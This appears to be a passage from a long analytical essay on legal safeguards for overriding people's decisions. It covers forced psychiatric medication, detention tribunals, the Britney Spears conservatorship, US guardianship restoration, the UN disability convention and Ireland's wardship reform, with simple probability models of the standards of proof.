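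Most of these protections depend on someone noticing a problem. Without an authorisation, no best interests assessor visits and no relative is officially the person's representative, a role that Wildbore says comes with access to legal aid. Garden Court Chambers' *Impact of AGNI deprivation of liberty and the Court of Protection* warns that families already managing complex care may struggle to find a lawyer or pay for a case.

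Burrows also worried about losing regular reviews, and recalled P's case. After a hearing, staff at P's bungalow had rewritten his records, leaving out that he had tried to hit them and that one of them had held him down. A colleague told the council. Because the case was still in court, the judge could appoint an independent social worker to investigate. In AR's case, the council agreed to pay for an advocate for a year, and Burrows decided that this, together with AR's family and the council's own duties, made a court review unnecessary. However, the council provided the advocate by choice, and another council might not do so.

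### Supervision by sensor

The Supreme Court listed electronic monitoring among the measures that care providers could overuse or abuse, even in a person's own home. Judges take it into account. Loomes-Quinn (2026) reports that Senior Judge Hilder, of the Court of Protection, told the applicant in one case to list every restriction on the person, specifically including any cameras. AR's barrister argued that the cameras were intrusive because staff were always with him anyway. Burrows accepted that AR's supervision, including the cameras, seriously interfered with his autonomy, but still found that he was not confined.

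A door sensor that only alerts staff does not confine anyone. But if a carer always steers the resident back inside, as in one Dutch home, the sensor should count as a lock.

Under the new approach, hidden monitoring is less likely than visible monitoring to count as a deprivation of liberty. The Supreme Court held that if someone does not experience a restriction as a major intrusion, this points against a deprivation of liberty. The Dutch rules have a similar gap for sensors that a resident has never noticed. An assessor should therefore find out whether a resident knows she is being monitored before treating her contentment as consent.

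Sensors could also help show that a resident is not content. If a door sensor recorded 40 attempts to leave in a month, that would be strong evidence against a home's claim that she was settled, and staff would find the record harder to rewrite than a paper note if a copy went straight to the council. The record would not show why she went to the door, just as nobody knows why AR tries the garden gate. A record with no attempts would look the same whether a resident was happy or sedated, so a home should never be able to use it as proof of consent.

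## Forced medication and psychiatric detention: panels and tribunals

Valerie's family believe that medication stopped her asking to go home, and nobody outside the care home had to approve the drugs. In the 1980s, a prison in Washington State had to hold a committee hearing before it could inject an unwilling prisoner with antipsychotics. Mental health law has used committees, tribunals and juries to decide such cases for decades. Unlike dementia care law, it often lets these bodies overrule people who have the capacity to refuse.

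### A committee approves the injections

Walter Harper went to prison for robbery in 1976 and took antipsychotic drugs voluntarily for about six years. The state paroled him in 1980, then returned him to prison after he assaulted two nurses. It sent him to the Special Offender Center, a 144-bed prison for convicts with serious mental illness. In November 1982 he refused to keep taking the drugs, and he later told a hearing he would rather die than take them.

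Under the Center's policy, psychiatrists could medicate an unwilling prisoner only if he had a mental disorder and was gravely disabled or likely to do serious harm to himself, other people or their property. A committee of a psychiatrist, a psychologist and the Center's associate superintendent, none of them involved in his treatment or diagnosis at the time, had to agree. Two votes were enough if one was the psychiatrist's.

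The prisoner got at least 24 hours' notice of the hearing, and staff could not medicate him during that time. The notice gave the tentative diagnosis, the facts behind it and the reasons for the drugs. He could attend the hearing, call witnesses and question staff. He could not have a lawyer, but a lay adviser who understood psychiatry and had no earlier part in the case helped him. After the decision, he had 24 hours to appeal to the superintendent, who had 24 hours to rule. He could also ask a state court to review the decision.

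A committee looked at the case again after seven days. If it approved further treatment, the treating psychiatrist reviewed the case every 14 days and reported to the prison system's medical director, but the approval had no end date. A later version of the policy required a new hearing every 180 days.

The Center medicated Harper for about a year, and again from late 1983 until June 1986. He sued, and Washington's highest court held that only a judge could approve such treatment. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the US Supreme Court reversed that decision, six to three. The majority held that a state may force the drugs on a seriously mentally ill prisoner who is a danger to himself or others, if they serve his medical interests. The state does not have to show that the prisoner lacks the capacity to refuse, and no court had ever found Harper incompetent.

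Mill's harm principle might support forcibly medicating a prisoner who attacks other people, although Mill did not have in mind drugs that change how a person thinks. If a prisoner endangers only himself, understands what the drugs do and refuses them, medicating him is hard paternalism.

### Would a judge have been worth the trouble?

To decide whether Harper was entitled to a judge, the court used a test from a dispute about disability benefits. The government had stopped George Eldridge's payments without holding a hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court held that the procedure a person is owed depends on three factors:

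- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it
- the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge lost, partly because he could have a hearing later and would get all his back pay if he won.

The balance can be written as an inequality, although the court did not do so. Let r be the amount by which a safeguard lowers the chance of a wrongful override, d the amount by which it raises the chance of blocking a justified one, and C its cost. With W and H defined as in the threshold formula, the safeguard is worth having when

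rW > dH + C

W was much larger for Harper than for Eldridge, because a later hearing cannot undo an injection. The majority accepted that 10% to 25% of patients on antipsychotic drugs develop tardive dyskinesia, which causes uncontrollable movements and is sometimes irreversible. About 10% of those cases are severe, so this side effect alone seriously harms between 1% and 2.5% of patients on the drugs. The American Psychological Association told the court that more than 25% of patients develop the condition.

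The majority thought r was small because whether Harper was ill and dangerous was mainly a medical question, and a judge who met him once would know less than doctors who saw him regularly. H was large, since Harper's records showed at least 20 reported assaults on inmates and staff. The majority also worried about C, because hearings would take money and staff time away from treatment.

The argument about cost is weaker than it sounds. In dissent, Justice Stevens cited a Massachusetts case in which only 12 of 1,000 patients refused drugs for prolonged periods during the two years that a court order restricted forced medication. At that rate, the Center, with 144 beds, would have about two such refusals in two years. Prisoners may refuse more often, but even ten times as many refusals would mean about 17 hearings in two years, or about nine days in court if each took half a day.

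### Can a colleague be neutral?

The court had already allowed doctors to decide similar cases. *Parham v. J.R.* (1979) concerned children whose parents or guardians had them admitted to Georgia's state mental hospitals. The court required a "neutral factfinder" to interview the child, with the power to refuse admission, and required periodic review after that. But it held that a doctor on the hospital's staff could be the factfinder, if free to judge the case independently.

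The majority in *Parham* doubted that formal hearings would prevent many mistakes. It cited studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which commitment hearings for adults averaged 3.8 to 9.2 minutes. Hearings that short could hardly have protected anyone, but courts can hold longer ones.

Hospital staff can refuse to admit patients, and Atlanta's regional hospital turned away about a quarter of those whom community clinics referred to it. However, the state wanted to save its expensive hospital places for those who needed them, so its interest matched a child's interest in staying free. In Harper's prison, the institution's interest could conflict with the prisoner's, because a sedated prisoner is easier to manage.

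In *Vitek v. Jones* (1980), Nebraska had moved a prisoner to a mental hospital. The court upheld his right to notice, a hearing, an independent decision-maker and written reasons. Four justices also wanted the state to provide a lawyer for any prisoner who could not afford one. Justice Powell, whose vote settled the point, thought that "qualified and independent assistance" from a non-lawyer would be enough. The majority in *Harper* relied on both cases to accept a committee drawn from the prison's own staff.

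Stevens objected that committee members had two conflicts of interest. They reviewed the work of colleagues who in turn reviewed theirs, and as regular staff they had to think about keeping order as well as the patient. Harper's records illustrate the first conflict. In October 1982 Dr Petrich, who was treating him, recommended forced medication, and a committee that included Dr Loeken approved it for seven days. Petrich then took Loeken's place on the committee, voted for long-term medication, and prescribed more of it the same day. When Harper returned to the Center in late 1983, Loeken became his main doctor, and Petrich later sat on three of the committees that reviewed his treatment.

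The records also suggest that the second conflict was real. In October 1982 Petrich added a drug partly to sedate Harper at night, which would spare other residents and staff from supervising him so closely. Harper's lay advisers were little help. The first, a nurse from another institution, asked three questions at his hearing. The next five, all apparently from the Center's own staff, never spoke.

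The majority replied that Stevens had picked isolated passages from hundreds of pages, that the trial court had found Harper's treatment consistent with good practice, and that there was no evidence bias had affected the decision. But a prisoner can hardly prove bias from minutes that the prison writes, so Stevens was right to judge the committee by its structure. He described the choice as "between decisionmakers who are biased and those who are not," so his objection did not depend on preferring judges to doctors.

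The majority also doubted that outsiders would decide differently. The two opinions cite these figures:

| Reviewer | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent doctor | Oregon hospital | Agreed with forced medication in 95% of cases |
| Independent psychiatrist | Ohio | Upheld the internal reviewer in 100% of cases |
| Internal reviewer | Ohio | Approved forced medication in 75% of cases |
| Internal panel | Minnesota hospital | Approved forced medication in 67% of cases |
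| Independent psychiatrist | New Jersey, 1980 | Stopped or reduced 59% of dosages |
| Internal reviewers | New Jersey, later | Stopped or reduced 2.5% of dosages |

In Ohio, the internal reviewer had already rejected a quarter of the proposals, so the outside psychiatrist may have had few mistakes left to find. The figures therefore do not show that outsiders are more deferential. Oregon and Minnesota are hard to compare because their patients and doctors differed.

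New Jersey offers a better comparison because the figures cover one state before and after it changed its system. The fall from 59% to 2.5% is striking, even though the figures come from a public advocate's brief in support of Harper and count reduced doses as well as stopped ones. Some of the fall may be harmless, if the outside psychiatrists had already corrected the worst prescriptions. Stevens warned that hospitals adjust their practice to whoever reviews it. Still, the figures strongly suggest that an outside reviewer sometimes makes a difference. A psychiatrist from another institution, with the power to stop the drugs, could have answered Stevens's objection without requiring a judge to choose a dose.

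### What would have ended the treatment?

Periodic review works only if some evidence would persuade the reviewers to stop the treatment. At a hearing in May 1985, the committee found that Harper's behaviour there did not show grave disability or a danger to himself, but it continued the medication because of his history of violence, which could never change. His current behaviour could also seem a reason to continue, since calm suggested that the drugs were working and violence that he needed them.

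A supervised period without drugs would have been a better test, and something like it happened by accident. In November 1983 the state moved Harper to another prison, where he took no medication. Two weeks later a psychiatrist there reported that he had shown no behaviour that would justify forced medication. But his condition got worse, and after a month he was back at the Center. The longer observation deserves more weight, because some antipsychotic injections keep working for four to six weeks. For the same reason, 24 hours without medication before a hearing may be too short for a prisoner to argue his case with a clear head.

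### How sure is "clear and convincing"?

In 1975 Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. Texas had already committed him temporarily seven times in six years. He admitted he was mentally ill but denied he was probably dangerous. After a six-day trial, a jury decided that he needed to be in hospital.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered how sure such a jury must be, and held that indefinite commitment requires at least "clear and convincing" evidence. This standard is stricter than the one for an ordinary dispute about money, where one side wins if its case is more likely than not, but less strict than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

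The court gave no percentages, and this table's figures for the second and third standards are assumptions. The threshold formula shows what each standard implies about the two kinds of error.

| Standard of proof | Threshold for p | Implied view of a wrongful override |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 50% | As bad as the harm it was meant to prevent |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | Three times as bad |
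| Beyond reasonable doubt | 91% | Ten times as bad |

The court's main reasons fit the formula well. It rejected the lowest standard because wrongful confinement harms a person much more than wrongful release harms the state. It rejected the highest because doctors and relatives could correct a wrongful commitment, which reduces W, and because going without treatment also harms someone who is seriously ill, which increases H. The court may have been too hopeful about corrections, since hospitals tend to protect themselves by keeping patients, as Livermore and colleagues had observed eleven years earlier.

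The court also argued that psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain for the state ever to prove dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt. That is a poor reason for a lower standard, because uncertain evidence lowers p, which should mean that fewer people are confined, and does not make a wrongful confinement less bad. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article about the case, argues that the court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that the lower standard harms patients' health and public safety.

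Even the middle standard can be less demanding than it looks, because the jury usually has to be sure only that there is a risk of harm, not that the harm will happen. Suppose jurors are 75% sure that a man has a one-in-five chance of seriously hurting somebody, and think he otherwise has no chance of doing so. The probability of harm is then 15%, which by the formula justifies confining him only if the harm would be at least 5.7 times as bad as a wrongful confinement. A statute that requires clear and convincing evidence of a "substantial risk" therefore lets the jury decide how large a risk is enough, which matters more than how sure they must be of it.

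Harper's committee did not have to meet even the standard of clear and convincing evidence, which the majority thought "neither required nor helpful" when medical staff make the decision. A state can therefore inject a prisoner with drugs that may do permanent damage on weaker evidence than it needs to commit someone to hospital indefinitely. Stevens replied that the standard exists to reduce mistakes, and that doctors also make mistakes.

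### England's tribunal hears the case afterwards

Addington had a jury trial before his indefinite commitment. In England, doctors and social workers usually act before any hearing. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, a hospital can normally detain someone if two doctors recommend it and a specially trained professional, often a social worker, applies for it. Section 2 allows detention for up to 28 days for assessment, and section 3 allows up to six months for treatment, after which the hospital can renew the detention.

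The patient can then apply to the mental health tribunal, where a judge sits with a psychiatrist and a specialist lay member who has experience of mental health care. The panel therefore has the medical knowledge that the majority in *Harper* wanted, without having to judge a close colleague's work. The patient can have a free lawyer, whatever their income.

A section 2 patient has 14 days to apply to the tribunal, and the hearing should be held within a week of the application. A section 3 patient can apply once in the first six months and once in each later period of detention. The patient's nearest relative can sometimes apply too. If nobody applies, the hospital must refer the case after six months, and again if three years (one year for a child) pass without a hearing. Six months is a long time to wait, but automatic referral protects patients who are too ill, too sedated or too discouraged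 to apply, and something similar would have helped Valerie.

The hospital has to prove that the grounds for detention are met. Until 2001 the patient had to prove that they were not met, which the Court of Appeal found incompatible with Article 5 of the European Convention. If the hospital fails to prove its case, the tribunal must discharge the patient, at once or on a later date. The tribunal may discharge most patients even if the hospital proves its case. It can recommend leave or a transfer to another hospital, but cannot order either.

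The case digest *Addington v Texas* lists two patients' cases from 2005 in which English judges considered *Addington* but kept the ordinary civil standard, so the hospital needs to show only that its case is more likely than not to be true. Under the formula, this treats wrongly detaining someone as no worse than wrongly releasing them. One defence is that a later tribunal can correct the error, but the American court also counted on later corrections and still required stronger proof.

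The clinician in charge can give most medication without the patient's consent for three months. After that, if the patient refuses or cannot consent, an independent doctor has to certify that the treatment is appropriate. The tribunal does not make either decision. The independent doctor's role is close to that of the outside psychiatrist Harper never had, but by the time this doctor reviews the case, the patient may have spent three months on drugs they should never have been given.

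Detention does not depend on whether a patient has capacity, and neither does most forced medication of detained patients. A woman with capacity can refuse surgery that would save her life, yet a hospital may detain her and give her antipsychotic drugs she has understood and refused. Danger to other people is an argument for treating her differently, but if she endangers only herself, it is hard to see why a psychiatric diagnosis should make her decision count for less.

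### What the 2025 Act changes

Parliament has begun to reform this system. Simon Wessely's independent review in 2018 led to a white paper in 2021 and a draft bill in 2022 (Royal College of Psychiatrists, *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent*, 2026). The *Mental Health Act 2025* became law on 18 December 2025, but most of it does not apply yet.

The Act will tighten the grounds for detention. At present, section 2 requires that a patient ought to be detained for their own health or safety or to protect others. The new wording requires that "serious harm" could occur if the patient were not detained, and that the patient ought to be detained given "the nature, degree and likelihood of the harm". A section 3 patient must also need treatment that the hospital cannot provide without detaining them, and appropriate treatment must be available.

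This wording closely matches the threshold formula. The nature and degree of the harm determine H, and its likelihood is p. The list leaves out W, the damage that detention does to the patient, though a tribunal could consider it when deciding whether somebody "ought" to be detained. The Act also makes "least restriction" one of the principles for its code of practice. But it sets no minimum likelihood of harm, so two panels could still disagree about whether to detain a patient with a one-in-ten chance of serious harm.

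Section 2 patients will have 21 days to apply to the tribunal instead of 14, according to Mental Health Law Online's *MHA 2025 information update* (2026). The first automatic referral for section 3 patients will come after three months instead of six, and later ones every year. These changes may help patients more than the new grounds do, because a better test doesn't help patients whose cases never reach a tribunal.

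Hospitals will no longer be able to detain people under section 3 because of autism or a learning disability alone. In England, detained patients who are autistic or have a learning disability will get a review of their care within 14 days for children and 28 days for most adults, then at least once a year. Staff will have to consider the review's recommendations but need not follow them.

After this reform, a hospital might instead confine the same person under the Mental Capacity Act, and the UK Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026 may mean that nobody outside the hospital has to authorise it. That person would then be in much the same position as HL at Bournewood. The government should close this gap before the new rule takes effect.

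Some provisions that came into force on 18 February 2026 let the government transfer a wider range of detainees to hospital. Others concern patients whom a criminal court has sent to hospital under special restrictions. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* explains that such a patient can now leave hospital under conditions that still deprive them of their liberty, if there is a risk of serious harm to others. The tribunal previously had no power to impose such conditions. The change may help a patient who could live safely in a closely supervised flat but would otherwise stay on a ward. It could also lead to tighter conditions for someone whom a tribunal would previously have released under looser ones. Mental Health Law Online's *MHA amendments on 18 February 2026* (2026) also lists automatic tribunal referrals for these patients, which should help identify conditions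 that last too long.

According to Kennedys' *The UK Mental Health Act 2025*, the first major phase of reform is expected in 2027, after staff training and a new code of practice. Until the government sets dates for the reforms, the old grounds and time limits continue to apply.

### Does a low discharge rate prove that the tribunal is a rubber stamp?

English tribunals discharge only a minority of the patients whose cases they hear. Critics can take this as a sign that panels defer to the treating doctor, who has known the patient for weeks, while the panel may meet the patient for an hour or two. The tribunal's defenders reply that a pending hearing makes clinicians reconsider the detention, so the weakest cases for detaining someone never reach a panel.

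The disagreement is partly about which patients to count. A similar issue arose in *Mathews*, where the two sides offered reversal rates for disability decisions ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%. The higher figure counted only decisions that claimants had appealed to the later stages. The Court wrote that "bare statistics" rarely show whether a procedure is fair (FindLaw).

An invented example shows how much this matters for a tribunal. Suppose that 1,000 patients apply and 200 of them should not be in detention. Before the hearings, clinicians discharge 150 of those 200, along with 100 of the others, who recovered sooner than expected. The tribunal hears the remaining 750 cases. If it makes no mistakes, it discharges 50 patients, or just under 7%. A critic who saw only that percentage might call the tribunal a rubber stamp, even though 300 of the 1,000 applicants were discharged and every decision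 was right.

A careless panel that discharged 50 patients at random would have the same discharge rate, so we can't use that rate to distinguish the two tribunals. The careless panel would free only three or four of the 50 patients whom the hospital should not be holding, and would release 46 or 47 others who needed to stay.

The defenders also have to explain why clinicians discharge patients before a hearing. Many would have done so anyway, since people recover and detention under section 2 runs out after 28 days. Others may reconsider because they have to write a report and defend it in front of the patient's lawyer. A few may discharge someone too early because they want to avoid this work. If clinicians act only because they fear losing, the tribunal can keep influencing them in this way only if it overrules them often enough for them to keep expecting that they might lose.

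Researchers could test the reply using hearing dates. A patient's date depends partly on when a panel is free, so some patients wait three days while similar patients wait seven. The upcoming hearing is probably causing some discharges if they rise just before it in both groups, but probably not if both groups leave at the same rate regardless of the date.

Researchers could test how far panels defer to the treating doctor by giving them written cases with identical facts, in which the doctor recommends detention in one version and discharge in the other. Some difference in the panels' decisions would be reasonable, because the doctor's opinion is evidence. But if nearly every panel changed its decision to match the recommendation, the hearing would add little to the doctor's view, even if the tribunal discharged many patients.

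## Guardianship: courts that remove and restore the right to decide

A guardianship court in the United States can take away a person's right to make almost all decisions, including those about money, housing, medical treatment and sometimes marriage, and give it to somebody else, usually for life. A judge makes the order after hearing evidence, so on paper the person has far better protection than a ChatGPT user or a bank customer in Singapore. But the order takes away much of what the person would need to get it lifted, including control of their money, the power to hire a lawyer and the chance to practise making decisions.

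### From petition to order

Every state has its own law, but the steps are similar. Most states call the person who makes personal decisions a guardian and the person who manages money a conservator. California uses "conservator" for both.

1. A relative, hospital, care home or public agency files a petition explaining why the person cannot manage.
2. The person and their close relatives receive notice of the case.
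3. In many states the court appoints a lawyer for the person.
4. A doctor or psychologist reports on the person's abilities, and a court investigator may visit.
5. A judge holds a hearing. Most states require clear and convincing evidence, the standard that Frank Addington's case set for psychiatric commitment.
6. The judge gives the guardian either all decisions or a limited list. The guardian then reports to the court, usually once a year, and anyone managing money also files accounts.

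In an emergency, a judge can appoint a temporary guardian within days and leave most of these steps until later.

Courts often skip the more careful options. In a sample of Indiana court records, nearly all petitioners asked for full guardianship and 1% asked for a limited one. In many cases the person was not at the hearing, or the file contained no evidence of incapacity beyond the petitioner's allegations.

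### Britney Spears, 2008 to 2021

On 1 February 2008, a Los Angeles court made James Spears temporary conservator of his daughter, the singer Britney Spears, a day after she entered hospital for psychiatric care for the second time in a month. A lawyer shared control of her money. The court made the arrangement permanent that October. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025), an essay on AI and human autonomy, says her father controlled her finances, her work, her daily schedule, and whether she could marry or have children. During the same years she went on world tours and performed complicated dance routines.

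Spears paid for her own conservatorship. Her father received about $16,000 a month, plus a share of the income from some of her shows. She also paid his lawyers and her own court-appointed lawyer, so she funded both sides of any dispute. They may all have believed that she needed a conservator, but they would also have lost income if the conservatorship had ended.

Britney Spears had a right to object to her conservatorship, but little chance to use it. In 2008 she tried to hire a lawyer, but the court ruled that she lacked the capacity to choose one. It appointed a lawyer instead, who represented her for 13 years. Her relatives could have asked the court to end the conservatorship, but the fans who campaigned under the slogan #FreeBritney had no standing, meaning no right to bring a case. In June 2021 Spears told the judge, "I just want my life back," and said she had not known that she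 could ask the court to end the conservatorship.

Spears's conservatorship ended less than five months later. In July the judge let her choose her own lawyer. In September her father, who had opposed his removal, asked the court to end the conservatorship, and the judge suspended him as conservator. On 12 November the judge ended the conservatorship. Nobody objected, and the judge did not require a new psychiatric assessment. Spears had probably changed very little since June, but she now had a lawyer who was pressing for her release.

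California now requires judges to accept the lawyer a person under conservatorship prefers, unless that lawyer has a conflict of interest or cannot represent the person vigorously. This rule would have helped Spears in 2008, but it does less for someone without money for a lawyer or public support.

### Asking for the rights back

*Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018), an American Bar Association guide, lists three grounds on which a court can end a guardianship. The person may have regained the ability to decide, may now have enough support to manage without a guardian, or may never have met the criteria for guardianship.

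Either the person under guardianship or the guardian can ask the court to end or narrow the order. The National Guardianship Association's professional standards require guardians to do so if the person regains abilities or wants to challenge the order. Some guardians comply, but others oppose the request because they fear that someone will exploit the person or because they would lose their fees.

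People seeking restoration can have difficulty finding a lawyer. When Wood and Pogach wrote, only 12 states guaranteed them a court-appointed one. Elsewhere they rarely had the money to hire a lawyer, and lawyers were wary of taking on a client whom a court had found unable to make contracts. Some lawyers also argue for what they think is best for the client, even if the client disagrees, so a woman who asks for her rights back could have a lawyer who tells the judge to refuse.

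States differ on what a person under guardianship must prove to have their rights restored. Two states followed a model law under which the person only had to present enough evidence to make a plausible case. Whoever opposed restoration then had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the person still needed a guardian. Seven states required the person to show that restoration was more likely than not to be justified, and eight required the person to provide clear and convincing evidence.

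This difference decides many cases. Suppose "clear and convincing" means 75% sure. If a woman has to prove that she can manage, she wins only if the judge thinks the probability that she can is at least 75%. If her guardian has to prove that she can't, she wins as long as the judge puts that probability above 25%. When the judge's estimate falls between 25% and 75%, the result depends on who carries the burden of proof, so the same woman with the same evidence would leave guardianship in one state and stay under it in another.

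The model law's rule seems right. The state should have to justify an override again if it wants to continue it, as English hospitals must before a tribunal. The judge who first decided the question was assessing the person as they were then, sometimes after a very short hearing. This weakens the usual argument against the rule, which is that a judge has already decided.

### Proving a skill that nobody lets you use

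Judges mostly rely on a clinician's report and on how the person comes across in court. Some also hear from friends, relatives and care workers about how the person copes from day to day. The best evidence should be the person's own record of managing their affairs, but they can't build one while a guardian pays every bill. The guardian can take the credit if the person's life is going well, and overspending pocket money seems to confirm that the person needs a guardian. Walter Harper's prison committee had the same problem in judging whether he still needed antipsychotic drugs.

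Wood and Pogach describe a case in which a guardianship outlasted the medical crisis that prompted it. A woman in her thirties in Washington, DC, was too ill to consent to life-saving treatment, so a court made a relative her guardian. She recovered and went to a nursing home. She wanted to leave and seemed able to live in the community, but her guardian would not help plan the move, so she needed a lawyer and a court case to get out.

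A trial period could produce the missing evidence. Suppose someone who can handle a weekly budget makes a serious mistake in one week out of 50, and someone who can't makes one in every five weeks. A judge who thinks there is only a 10% chance that a man can manage lets him try for 26 weeks. If he makes no serious mistakes, the probability becomes

0.1 × 0.98²⁶ / (0.1 × 0.98²⁶ + 0.9 × 0.8²⁶) ≈ 0.96

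Even with one serious mistake, it would be 64%. The judge should not insist on a perfect record, because 41% of people who can manage would make at least one serious mistake in that time. The error rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that one week's result doesn't affect the next. Managing a weekly budget is also a poor test of how he would respond to a stranger who offers to double his savings. Still, six months of ordinary life would be more informative than an hour in a courtroom, and the guardian could step in before the losses became large.

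### How many people get out?

The best American figures come from a 2017 study by the ABA and Virginia Tech, which found 275 terminations in four states over three years, or about 92 a year. Courts nationwide supervise perhaps 1.3 million adult guardianships. If those four states had an average share of them, about one person in 1,100 regained their rights each year. This estimate is very rough because nobody knows how many guardianships the four states had.

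A low rate does not show that courts are wrongly keeping people under guardianship, since many of those people have dementia and will not recover. But the ABA study concluded that an unknown number of adults stay under guardianship longer than they need it, and that others never needed it. Financial Advisor's *Adults Under Guardianship Should Have Chance To Regain Rights, ABA Says* reports that the study called guardianship both a "gulag and a godsend".

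Records are too poor to show which description fits more people. According to AARP's *Adult Guardianship*, little is known about how many people are under guardianship, who they are or why courts appointed their guardians. Courts lack money for collecting data, their computer systems differ, and they have no standard way of recording cases. The Civil Court Data Initiative's *Understanding Adult Guardianship Through Civil Court Data* is at an early stage of analysing court records from across the country. In 2021 the Fourth National Guardianship Summit recommended that states give people full access to restoration as soon as possible after a court restricts a right, but without better records nobody can check which states do so.

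### The case against all substitute deciders

The most radical critics of guardianship want to abolish it, not just improve its procedures. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted this as a ban on substitute decision-making. The committee said states must replace guardianship with support, and cannot keep guardianship for difficult cases even if they also offer support.

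The committee separates legal capacity, which is the right to hold rights and exercise them, from mental capacity, which varies from person to person. In its view, poor decision-making skills never justify removing legal capacity, even for a single decision. It rejects tests of whether someone can understand and weigh information, partly because officials apply them mainly to disabled people. It also objects to denying people a basic right because they fail a test that is supposed to measure the inner workings of the mind. On this reading, the Mental Capacity Act conflicts with the convention, as does any law that lets a court appoint a guardian against the person's will.

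Some people, such as a woman in a coma, cannot express a will however much support they get. The committee says others should then act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences, not on what they think is good for her. Critics say this is still substitute decision-making, because somebody has to choose the interpretation.

The change of test matters even though, as the critics say, somebody else still decides. Suppose a farmer who has always sworn never to leave his farm has a severe stroke. A guardian who asks what is best for him might choose a nursing home with good physiotherapy, while someone who asks what he would have wanted might choose a bed in his own kitchen and accept a worse recovery.

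The committee's approach works less well for people whose wishes conflict. The woman with gangrenous feet wanted to live and to keep her feet, and no supporter could give her both. Whoever chose between those wishes would be deciding for her. It is safer to name that person openly as the decision-maker and let a court check the decision than to call them a supporter and leave the decision unchecked.

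The text of Article 12 also partly supports the critics. It requires safeguards for measures relating to legal capacity, and says these measures must apply for the shortest time possible and be regularly reviewed by an independent body. The committee reads this as a check on support, but it could equally describe a limited guardianship. When Ireland ratified the convention in 2018, it declared its understanding that the convention still allowed substitute decisions in appropriate cases.

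### Three levels of support

Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 shows how a country can adopt most of the committee's ideas without all of them. Lavelle Partners' *The Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* sets out three arrangements:

- A decision-making assistant helps someone gather information, understand it and communicate a choice. The person makes the decision alone.
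- A co-decision-maker, whom the person chooses and trusts, makes decisions jointly with them. They must register the agreement with a public body, the Decision Support Service.
- A decision-making representative, whom a court appoints, makes particular decisions for someone who cannot make them even with help. The representative must follow the person's will and preferences as far as practicable.

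Only the last takes a decision away from the person. Support has its own dangers, since an assistant who explains the options can also steer the choice, and a son who helps his mother read her bank statements can also steal her savings. Registration lets an outsider look for such abuse, but it won't expose pressure applied privately at home.

American courts have also begun to accept support as a reason to end guardianship. Wood and Pogach report that Jamie Beck, 27, was the first person in Indiana to regain her rights by showing that she could manage with services and a supported decision-making agreement. The American Bar Association's *Report to the House of Delegates* urges states to make courts consider such support both before they impose a guardianship and when someone asks to end one.

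### Ireland empties its wardship system

The Irish law replaces wardship, under which the High Court took over the affairs of people "of unsound mind". The Lunacy Regulation (Ireland) Act 1871 governed the system. A ward lost the right to make decisions in general, and a "committee", usually a relative, managed their daily affairs under the court's supervision. The High Court had three years from 26 April 2023 to review and discharge every adult ward.

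Ireland did not come close to discharging all its wards. The National Disability Authority's *The journey from wardship to supported decision-making* (2026) reports that only 250 people had left wardship by the end of November 2025, while 210 had died waiting and 166 had entered on applications already under way. The official starting figure of 2,173 wards included 277 people who had already died. About 1,400 wards were still waiting on 17 March 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Looming wardship deadline can't be met without disruption* (2026).

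Parliament therefore changed the deadline. The Irish Statute Book's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) lets the High Court extend the time in an individual case for good reason, and again in exceptional circumstances, but no extension for these wards can go beyond 25 October 2027. To finish by then, the court had to clear about 17 cases a week from mid-March. In the preceding weeks the number of wards had fallen by only about 11 a week, and some of that fall may have been due to deaths.

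Many families did not want to leave wardship. They valued the court's management of the money and its power to obtain services. The wards' funds totalled €1.7 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Fears over management of €1.7bn fund linked to slow exit from wardship* (2026). When few families applied, the president of the High Court said he was personally against forcing people out and found it incongruous to force anyone to regain their autonomy (The Irish Times, 2025). The courts later listed the remaining cases without waiting for families to apply.

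That looks like the better policy, because the committee that fails to apply is often a relative who finds wardship convenient, and the ward may not know that leaving is possible. Spears did not know this either, despite her wealth. The National Disability Authority interviewed wards who were unsure what was happening or had never understood the process.

The results so far suggest that some people had lost their rights for no good reason:

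| Outcome of discharge | By end of November 2025 | By end of January 2026 | Added in those two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support needed | 33 | 35 | 2 |
| Co-decision-maker | 22 | 31 | 9 |
| Representative | 195 | 260 | 65 |
| Total | 250 | 326 | 76 |

The January figures come from the law firm Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2026). About 11% of the wards who had left by then needed no formal support, but the share among the latest 76 was under 3%, possibly because the most able wards applied first. If the share among the 1,400 still waiting in March was between those figures, about 40 to 150 people were under the court's control even though they needed no formal support to decide.

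A critic who follows the UN committee would focus on the bottom row of outcomes, which shows that four in five people left wardship only to have a court appoint someone else to decide for them. This is partly because wards tend to have severe disabilities. But the National Disability Authority, whose researchers observed 66 discharge hearings, also found a gap in the law. Eight people at those hearings were able to make decisions with a co-decision-maker, but only three got one. The other five had nobody suitable in their lives, so the court appointed a representative to decide for them. The state keeps a panel of professional representatives but has no equivalent panel of co-decision-makers. Creating one would require a change in the law and would probably do more for autonomy than renaming any of the roles.

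For some people, no panel would make a difference. The Irish Times' *Mother distressed that new law requires disabled son's discharge from wardship* (2026) describes a young man with profound disabilities who needs two carers at all times. Nobody disputed that he could not make decisions about his welfare or finances. The High Court made his mother his representative and ordered a review of his capacity after three years. For this family, the reform mostly moved work from a court office to his mother, who was exhausted and distressed at having to take over his finances as well as his care.

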